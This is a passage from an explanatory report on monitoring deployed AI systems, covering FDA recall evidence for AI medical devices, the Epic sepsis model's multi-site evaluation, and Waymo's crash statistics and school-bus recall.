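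*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, gives less clear evidence on this point. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8 percent had been recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. After adjustment, the clearest difference was for devices whose records did not show whether a study existed, but even that estimate was compatible with no difference.

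Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries for warnings about the 43 recalled devices. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of them. Seven others appeared only in the European notices, which suggests that regulators would benefit from pooling their records. Some of these notices may have followed the recall, though, because manufacturers issue them when they correct a problem. The search relied on device and company names, so it could have missed reports, but the results give little reason to expect that MAUDE will reveal a fault before the manufacturer acts.

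According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, AI devices have lower rates of recalls and reported harm than other devices cleared through the same FDA pathway. They may be safer, since most never touch the patient. But their failures are also harder to notice, and many of the harms people do notice probably go unreported, as with drugs.

### Changes approved in advance

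Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes to a device together with the device. It submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU AI Act's exception for planned modifications is similar, but for most hiring tools the provider approves its own plan.

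A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining every three months on recent patients. The manufacturer could release the new version only if its AUC on fresh data was at least 0.80 and had not fallen by more than 0.03 for any patient group listed in the plan. A new purpose, such as predicting heart failure, would need a separate application.

Such a plan can fail if treatment has altered the data. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) explains that effectively treating high-risk patients can make a model's original predictions inaccurate. Retraining the model can make matters worse. In the last column of the earlier table, only 4 percent of flagged patients deteriorated, because doctors had treated them. A model retrained on those records could learn to rate such patients as low-risk and stop flagging them. It might still pass its tests,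 since the tests would use the same kind of data. A sound plan would therefore call for records of who was treated after an alert and require the manufacturer to account for that treatment.

### Four health systems and one method

Wong, Currey and colleagues' study of the second Epic model shows how hospitals can check a shared tool together. Four US health systems started collecting data as soon as they switched to the new version and continued for between two and about 17 months. They all used the same definition of sepsis and the same measures. As in the vaccine safety databases, each analysed its own records and shared no patient data with the others.

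To make the results comparable, the researchers looked up the score at each site that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patient encounters | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
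| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but the same score meant very different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40 percent of its sepsis cases. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan had to flag about 19 percent of patients and MetroHealth only about 5 percent. The model worked less well at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres, where patients tended to have more complicated conditions and more often developed sepsis late in their stay.

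The figures leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for such patients. At Michigan, they made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, or about 42 percent of the total.

The researchers also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's rate of sepsis. Small numbers limit this finding. Oregon had only 53 Black patients with sepsis, so an estimate of the share of their cases caught has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

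Alerts may also have affected the results, since the definition of sepsis depended on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics. During the study, the new version sent alerts while the old one ran silently, so any such effect could have favoured the new version. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

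Joint studies of this kind matter most for smaller hospitals. A hospital with 5,000 patients a year and an average rate of sepsis would have about 165 cases. If the share of cases the model caught fell from 60 to 55 percent, the hospital would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the drop within a year. Twenty such hospitals would almost certainly detect it together, provided it occurred at all of them.

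Hospitals would have to repeat the analysis regularly to catch a slow decline. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* studied a risk model over several years in the health system for US military veterans, using one score per patient from each December. Using the same month makes the years comparable but cannot show changes between winter and summer.

### FDA asks for advice

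In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says many manufacturers evaluate their devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The FDA asked which measures people use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer investigation, and how clinicians' habits affect performance over time. It was most interested in methods already used on a large scale. The request states that it proposes no new policy, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

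So far, FDA has not turned the answers into monitoring requirements. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and again asked for views on monitoring after release. It received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

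FDA has also given a contract to ECRI, a US non-profit organisation for patient safety, to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in November that ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and gave no timetable or budget (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). In August, ECRI had already begun accepting reports of AI errors through its network for reporting device problems, and reports have begun to arrive. The network may attract reports that hospitals would not send to FDA, but it still depends on someone noticing that a prediction was wrong.

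### Who pays and who holds the data

Epic replied to the Michigan study that each hospital should choose its own thresholds and weigh missed cases against false alarms. Wong, Currey and colleagues, most of whom work at hospitals or their universities, also advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. The difference between thresholds of 14 and 37 shows why local testing is necessary. But local testing also means that hundreds of hospitals pay to check one company's product, and many of them may lack the staff to do it.

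Hospital researchers and safety groups want suppliers to make their models easier to examine. Singh has called for stronger regulation and for models that outsiders can easily test. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used, in a format like a nutrition label. Epic said in 2021 that its customers already had "complete transparency" into its model.

Businesses worry more about the cost of new rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include manufacturers, AI developers and health systems, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly designed framework could discourage investment and delay patients' access to useful tools. It also asks FDA to consider what is feasible for hospitals. In its 2025 request, FDA asked about incentives, obstacles and privacy but left open who should pay.

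As with hiring tools, the evidence is divided between hospitals, which know what happened to their patients, and manufacturers, which know what changed in each version. If the FDA adopted Babic and colleagues' proposal for quarterly reports, manufacturers would need results from hospitals to report usefully on accuracy.

The four health systems' method is a way to share the work without sharing patient records. A manufacturer could pay for the analysis as part of the cost of selling the device. An independent body would have to choose the measures, because a manufacturer that chose its own could again count sepsis from billing codes. Hospitals would also need to decide who can switch a device off. Schabacker advises them to settle this before they buy, along with who can declare the device safe to use again.

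## Driverless taxis in the United States

Researchers can calculate crashes per mile for driverless taxis, whereas FDA lacks a denominator for its reports on AI devices. Companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, and the largest operator, Waymo, publishes its mileage. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops the driving software and runs the taxis, so it would be both provider and deployer under the AI Act.

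### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and applied the formula behind the rule of three, with miles instead of job applications:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

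If a fleet drove this far without a death, its operator could claim with 95 percent confidence that the fleet's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe enough to release. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the necessary distance, about 275 million miles. In 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million.

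The figure of 275 million miles also applies only if there are no deaths. After one death the fleet would need about 435 million miles, and after two about 580 million. Showing that the cars are better would take far more miles than showing they are no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement.

After years of carrying paying passengers, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and were adding more than 4 million a week. This mileage does not settle whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and its safety page doesn't report deaths separately.

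The national rate is also an awkward standard for a taxi fleet because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate includes one death and the miles driven by both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo taxi, Waymo's rate includes the same death but only Waymo's miles.

### Compulsory crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order to 108 companies in June 2021. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA amends standing general order on automated vehicle crash reporting* (2021) explains that the order covers companies that make or operate driverless vehicles, or cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, regardless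 of who was at fault.

Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those that killed someone or set off an airbag. They have had five days since June 16, 2025, when the order's third amendment took effect. Operators of driverless vehicles report less serious crashes monthly, but no longer have to report those that cause only minor damage, according to the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025). The damage threshold is $1,000. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, says that some people had expected the government to repeal the order, but its basic structure stayed the same.

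The new reporting threshold makes it harder to compare crash counts from different years. In about 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mile per hour. If many such crashes no longer have to be reported, the number of reports will fall even if the taxis drive no more safely. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments should be less affected.

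The amended form also left out the zip code of the crash, which researchers use to compare taxis with human drivers in the same area. NHTSA restored it in September 2025. In a 2026 document, NHTSA still described the third amendment as the latest version of the order. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so Waymo supplies the mileage used to calculate its safety figures.

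### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes for the 271.3 million miles. The confidence intervals are calculated from these counts, assuming that the human rate is exact.

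| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. But the top row is based on three crashes, and Waymo counts a crash in that row only if it has obtained a police report that confirms the injury. Two more such crashes would lower the reduction to 91 percent. The evidence for single cities is weaker still. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two on average over the same distance, and by chance would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

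Comparisons between driverless taxis and human drivers depend heavily on the benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate because an estimated 32 percent of these crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

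Crash rates for the average human driver include crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would also like to compare its taxis with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated with Waymo on a study of insurance claims that used drivers of recent car models as a tougher benchmark. Across 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 percent fewer than drivers in general.

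Waymo's own researchers wrote the main papers behind the comparison, but the papers are peer-reviewed, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts still see limits, including that the taxis drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The crash rates also reflect the combined performance of the software and the remote staff who help the vehicles. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often such staff step in, and none would say.

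The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had trouble. In a June 2026 recall, NHTSA warned that the taxis could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. California barred Waymo from its freeways in November. Days later the company issued two more recalls over how its taxis handle closed freeway lanes and places where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

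### Taxis that passed stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and drivers generally have to wait. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. A local television station broadcast video of the incident.

NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 with only a single media report of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. Because the taxis were driving about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

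The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 20 times since the school year began in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school*. None of these passes had caused a collision, so the Standing General Order had not required Waymo to report them.

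Waymo's own monitoring had also picked up the problem. The company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces it to a software release of August 20 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The taxis already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. The new release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users, and the software sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting taxi was in the bus's way, so the taxi drove on.

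Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo installed corrected software in stages between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. By then every vehicle had the new software, so the recall required no further repairs.

The August release cannot explain every case. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), and at least some of them probably happened before the release. The Austin school district's lawyer complained that five passes happened after a November 5 letter in which Waymo described its software updates (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those taxis may not have received the correction yet, but the district also recorded passes in January, when all of them had it.

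A remote assistant's mistake caused one of these incidents. On January 12, 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Correcting the prediction software could not have prevented this mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

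On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

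The correction could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Waymo drove roughly ten times as far in the following year as in the two months when the faulty release was in wide use. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the following year, two thirds of the incidents came after the correction, but the rate per mile fell by about 80 percent. Parents could still reasonably object to 20 more incidents after the company had announced a solution.

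### Whether people do worse at school buses

Waymo has said since December 2025 that its taxis handle school buses better than human drivers do. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he estimates that the taxis are perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure.

A different rough calculation suggests that Waymo's taxis illegally pass school buses less often per mile than American drivers do. A survey cited by School Bus Fleet estimated about 39.3 million illegal passes a year in the United States. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate is about 12 passes per million miles. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's schools had counted 24 illegal passes by Waymo taxis as of mid-January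 2026. Even if the taxis had driven only 5 million miles in Austin by then, their rate would be about 5 per million.

Miles are a poor denominator here, though, because a taxi that drives downtown at midnight covers many miles without meeting a school bus. The two counts also come from different sources, a national survey and one district's cameras. A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by encounters with stopped buses, for taxis and human drivers on the same routes. Waymo says it handles thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure does not show how many of the buses had their stop arms out. The district's cameras could provide some of the data for this comparison, since they film human drivers too.

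### A good average and a repeated fault

The school bus fault hardly affects Waymo's safety record, because it caused no crashes. Even if five of the passes had each injured a child, Waymo would have had 188 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would still round to 82 percent. The average is accurate, but it can't show whether the taxis fail in one particular situation.

Breaking the average down by crash type helps only a little. Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected from human drivers, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. School buses have no category of their own, and an analyst would have to suspect a problem with them before creating that category.

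The average also combines many software versions. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, or 16 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 60 injury crashes over that distance, enough to reveal a large change in the overall rate. At the national rate, they would have caused about 0.17 deaths, so even a release that made deaths five times as likely could easily have caused none.

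A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses is mostly a danger on her own route, but Waymo's release put the same fault into 3,067 taxis in several cities. Because the taxis shared software and Waymo owned them all, the company could also correct the fault across the fleet within twelve days.

Waymo can also restrict its taxis before engineers have found a permanent fix. After discovering that the taxis might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on their operation and updated their maps. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had these changes by April 20, 2026, while the permanent fix was still in development. Similarly, a company whose hiring tool misread career gaps could send every CV with a gap to a recruiter until it had corrected the tool.

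### What hiring and welfare systems lack

Waymo publishes its miles by city, so outsiders can turn crash reports into rates. Hiring companies and welfare agencies also know how many applications their systems handle, but outsiders rarely get these figures by employer, office or software version. If an agency published them, complaints would be much easier to interpret, although it might still lack the narrower count needed to calculate the rate of a specific fault. Waymo's critics, for example, don't have a count of how often its cars encounter stopped buses.

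A crash is also easy to notice. People can see a dented door or an injured cyclist and know which vehicle was involved, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant usually sees no sign of an error.

Driverless taxis can also be compared with human drivers, because police forces have recorded crashes for decades and states estimate how far people drive. Few employers keep comparable records of their recruiters' mistakes. Amsterdam checked its caseworkers for bias, but to do so it had to investigate what the right decisions would have been. Researchers can count crashes without making such judgements, at least if they include all crashes regardless of fault, as Waymo does.

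The school bus case depended most on people outside Waymo. A television station, a school district and the police all had evidence that the company did not control, and the district could keep checking after Waymo said it had solved the problem. In hiring, by contrast, the employer and the provider hold nearly all the evidence. Equality bodies could do what the district did if they were able to repeat tests with paired CVs after each announced correction.
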